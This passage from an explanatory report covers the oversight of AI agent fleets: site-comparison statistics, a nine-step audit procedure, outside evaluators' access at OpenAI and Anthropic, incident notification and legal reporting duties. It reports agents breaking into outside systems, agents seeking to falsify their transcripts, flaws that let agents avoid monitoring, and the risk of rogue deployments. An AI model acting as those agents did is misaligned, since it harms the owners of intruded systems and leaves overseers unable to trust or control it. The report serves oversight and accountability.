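A heatwave can affect all 20 sites at once. If the forecasts handle hot weather badly, every site will use more energy than predicted, and averaging won't remove the error. Suppose that a fifth of each site's variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from weather that all the sites share and that lasts all week. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the week's average is then

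√(0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 140) ≈ 0.45

The shift of 0.5 is now only 1.1 standard errors from zero, instead of 5.9. More sites would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below √0.2, or about 0.45.

A software update shared by all the sites creates a different problem. Suppose every site receives new meter software on the day the controller changes, and the new software makes the meters read slightly high. The average reading really has shifted, and the calculation correctly rules out chance, but the operator will blame the controller for a fault in the meters.

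Comparison sites help with both problems. The operator picks ten sites at random for the new controller and leaves the old one running at the other ten. It then subtracts the second group's average from the first's. Weather that affects both groups equally cancels out, and so does the meter update, provided that both groups receive it:

| Comparison | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---:|
| One site, one day | 0.5 |
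| 20 independent sites, one day | 2.2 |
| 20 independent sites, seven independent days | 5.9 |
| 20 sites, seven days, shared weather | 1.1 |
| 10 changed and 10 unchanged sites, seven days, shared weather | 3.3 |

A staggered roll-out helps show whether the controller is causing a rise in energy use. The operator introduces the controller at five sites in the first week, five more in the second, and so on. If the controller is the cause, energy use should rise in each group when that group changes, whereas a heatwave or a meter update would affect all the groups on the same date. The first week's comparison, of five sites with 15, is a little weaker, at 2.9 standard errors, but at that point a faulty controller would be running at only a quarter of the sites.

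The comparison fails if the unchanged sites are affected too. Data centres can move computing work between sites, so a controller that makes one building less efficient may push work, and heat, into another. The operator should choose comparison sites that don't share load with the changed ones.

The same design works for a fleet of agents. An operator can introduce a new model at five sites and compare, for example, the number of blocked connections per run there with the number at the other 15. But agents that can reach a common service may pass on what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July. A habit that begins with the new model could then spread to sites still running the old one, and the difference between the groups would shrink as the problem grew. So the operator should also watch the total across all sites and check the graph for arrows from sites with the new model to sites with the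 old one.

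## Outside audits, incident reports and legal duties

An operator can learn a good deal about its agents by reviewing its monitors' flags, protecting its logs and comparing its sites. But its customers, its regulators and the owners of any system its agents broke into know only what the operator tells them. To check the operator's account, an outsider needs the agent register, the monitoring coverage figures, the raw records, authority to choose which records to read, and freedom to publish the findings.

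The register lists what there was to monitor, the coverage figures show how much of it the operator examined, and the raw records let an auditor check both. The choice of records matters because an operator can unintentionally leave out the worst ones. An early selection of transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. An auditor who isn't free to publish can inform only the operator.

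### An audit in nine steps

| Step | What the auditor does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree terms | Puts the dates, systems, access and publication rights in writing | The operator can narrow the scope or end the audit without the public knowing |
| 2. Check the register | Compares it with bills, identity logs and network records | A credential or a charge has no matching entry |
| 3. Recalculate coverage | Counts all runs, then the runs that a monitor examined | The operator's figure leaves out some kinds of run |
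| 4. Test the records | Checks the log's proofs, looks for gaps and compares it with an independent source | A proof fails, or outbound traffic matches no run |
| 5. Choose samples | Draws some runs at random and picks others for their risk | The operator picks the runs, or can't produce one the auditor asks for |
| 6. Plant bad runs | Follows each one from the monitor to a person's decision | The monitor flags a run and nobody acts |
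| 7. Reconstruct past cases | Interviews staff and establishes who knew what, and when | Staff dismissed a flag without a reason, or the dates conflict |
| 8. Publish | States the findings, what the auditor couldn't check and what the operator removed | The operator has to approve the conclusions |
| 9. Return | Repeats the failed tests after the repairs | Only the operator has confirmed that the repairs work |

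The order matters. An auditor who draws samples before checking the register learns only about the agents that the operator already knew it had.

Coverage figures often use the wrong denominator. Suppose the imagined operator reports coverage of 95%. The auditor finds that the operator counted only the 8,000 daily runs that use the company's standard agent software, and that a monitor examined 7,600 of them. The fleet has 10,000 runs a day, so its real coverage is 76%.

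Outsiders have made one such estimate at a large developer. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. About 6% to 25% was therefore ineligible by their estimate, a wide range given that they had access to the company's code. Eligible traffic can also go unmonitored. The researchers found several flaws that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the repairs, so step 9 is still outstanding.

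Anthropic's search for further incidents shows why an auditor needs both random and targeted samples. After finding a fourth incident in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

An auditor would want to know about the 472 million transcripts that the first scan rejected. If the auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing wrong, the share of bad ones would very probably be below 0.1%, but that could still be nearly 472,000 transcripts. Random reading can rule out a common problem but would almost certainly miss a handful of serious incidents. To find those, the auditor needs to start from something else, such as a list of every outbound connection from the evaluation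 machines, and trace each connection back to a transcript.

The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about its recall. Finding four out of four is compatible with a true recall as low as about 40%, and Anthropic already knew about these cases when it ran the search.

Reconstructing a past case requires the most access. METR published a proposal for such investigations in July 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments, and interview staff. They should also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations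 could establish the basic facts sooner.

### The terms outsiders have worked under

METR and Redwood had much less time than that at OpenAI after the July breach. OpenAI first offered Wijk and colleagues two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The last visit, on 15 and 16 August, was meant to give them the fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted the computing credits for the analysis.

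OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the scope as the single week of the attack, which is narrower than the formal limit but close to the practical one. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

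OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Their positive findings are well supported, but a lack of criticism on some point doesn't necessarily mean they approved.

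Measured against the audit procedure, this investigation did well on raw records and, eventually, on samples. It didn't examine the register or the coverage figures, and its terms excluded most of step 7. It is therefore a good account of what the agents did, but it can't tell readers much about how well OpenAI responded.

The monitoring test ran during much of the same period, on almost opposite terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and the devices it issued to them stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary.

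OpenAI could redact the summary too, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. It makes sense to keep the details of a security flaw out of a public report, but it is harder to justify hiding that something was removed, because readers then can't tell a complete summary from a selective one. METR and Redwood say they expect more transparency in future.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but did not think they could have made one highly robust against attempts to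 find and stop it.

The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. Any company that expected to look bad could have left silently before agreeing to a disclosure, so the results may favour companies with less to hide. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make the report of little use to a customer choosing between them.

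### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary pledges to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

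Two people familiar with the negotiations over the details told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

The first evaluator Anthropic announced was the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

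Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's arrangement conflicts with that principle, and a critical report could cost the firm much more than the evaluation contract.

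METR has better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

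METR can also describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This right gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much. So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

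The terms of a review affect what a reader can conclude from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. But the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but had no independent way to check its facts.

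The other publication is METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that, according to METR, redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR was able to disclose this, but anyone outside the two organisations still has to accept those conclusions partly on METR's word, which is better than relying on Anthropic's word but not as good as seeing the evidence.

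OpenAI announced four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares their terms:

| Assessor | Published terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Apollo Research | Four months inside the company; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
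| Transluce | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which the announcement doesn't define |

The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but its main criticism is valid on these terms. An employee studying the same questions wouldn't need advance approval to speak to each colleague, and an assessor who does need it will find it hard to do step 7 properly.

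METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, with a possible extension. If it began with the announcement, it ended on 4 November. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, contained no report on these incidents as of 23 November. METR had said that full investigations might take months, so the delay isn't evidence that anyone is suppressing the results. So far, the public account of what Claude did in those incidents comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

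### Telling the people affected

An audit may take months, but an organisation needs to know quickly when an agent has entered its systems. In a case involving OpenAI and a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the reported dates are that the access took place on 18 June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

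That makes 84 days from the access to the notification. OpenAI was unaware of the access for at least the first 44 days. Once it knew, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, while the second depended on how quickly OpenAI decided to report.

Anthropic was slow to notice its July incidents, but three days after identifying them it contacted the affected organisations, and three days after that it published its account.

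A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can shorten only the delay between awareness and reporting. The meaning of "aware" is also open to dispute, because staff may know of something weeks before their managers do, as with OpenAI's first message board. If the clock starts only when senior managers know, a company gains time when its staff fail to pass reports upwards. Starting the clock when any employee or monitor first identifies the activity would be safer.

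A useful first report gives four dates: when the activity began, when it first appeared in a record, when a person first noticed it, and when the operator stopped it. It also lists exact identifiers, such as account names, network addresses and credential fingerprints, so that the recipient can search its own logs for them. Identifiers like these linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's.

The first report should mostly leave out explanations of why the agent acted. Anthropic later qualified its July explanation, but the facts about the affected systems didn't depend on it, so the systems' owners could act on those facts immediately.

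### What the law requires

Most of the access described so far exists because a company agreed to it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, is voluntary too. The one-page accord names independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews.

Several laws do impose duties to keep records or report incidents:

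| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use these systems | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months; suppliers must report serious incidents | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
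| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

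The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a supplier must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

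Whether these rules cover an AI system depends on its purpose, so wide reach alone doesn't make an agent high-risk under the Act. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller whose failure could endanger a district heating network might therefore qualify. An agent that renews certificates for an online shop almost certainly wouldn't, even if it could reach several hundred servers.

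The legal minimum of six months is also a short time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, about seven months later. An operator that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the relevant records by then. The 180 days assumed earlier for the imagined fleet would fall slightly short of the minimum, since six months is at least 181 days.

The two state laws cover developers of frontier models. An ordinary company that rents such a model and gives it access to its servers isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duty to report under either law. Its contracts and data-protection law may still require it to notify someone.

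California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control of a model when this causes death or bodily injury. Nothing published about the July breach suggests that anyone was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers the July agents, which looked for ways to falsify their transcripts during a test of something else.

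Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the July breach was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. That is mostly true when an agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, though California requires some incidents to be reported. He supports two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

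A federal law could also remove some of the state duties. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. He thinks the draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, and that it isn't clearly better than passing nothing. An operator should therefore check which rules apply when an incident occurs instead of relying on an earlier list.

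### The dispute over disclosure

Companies have several good reasons to withhold information, including privacy. Anthropic released the transcript in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, so that others could examine it, but in July it held back the remaining transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Those transcripts describe how to enter real companies' systems and may contain their data.

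Another reason is that details of monitoring can help an attacker, or an agent, avoid it. Anthropic, for example, relies partly on secrecy to protect the gaps in its monitoring. An evaluator that holds such information also becomes a target. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

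Trade secrets are the most disputed reason. Reuters reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. The bar seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make evaluators harder to find, because few organisations have the necessary expertise. Having an employee watch interviews would do more harm, since staff may not speak freely in front of a colleague.

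The best evidence that disclosure helps comes from July, when OpenAI's account of its breach prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts and find three incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Other companies only needed to learn that agents in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet, which OpenAI could disclose without revealing any secret technique.

Disclosure also limits a company's power over its evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR's statements about how it chooses its words support her claim. More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter to ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

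Giving different readers different information at different times resolves much of the conflict. The public can see total coverage, the share of planted bad runs that reached a person, and the number and dates of incidents. An agent can't use these figures to work out which particular run will escape review. The auditor needs to know the exact gaps immediately, and the public can learn about them after the auditor has confirmed the repairs. The owner of an affected system should get everything that concerns that system, including material too private to publish.

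Some information needed to judge a risk is also commercially valuable. The length of a training run or the amount of computing power behind an agent fleet may be a trade secret, but it can also show how much opportunity the agents had to learn a bad habit. If the company alone decides what to remove from the public report, it has an incentive to remove too much. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full report and settle disagreements, while the auditor tells the public what kind of evidence is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.
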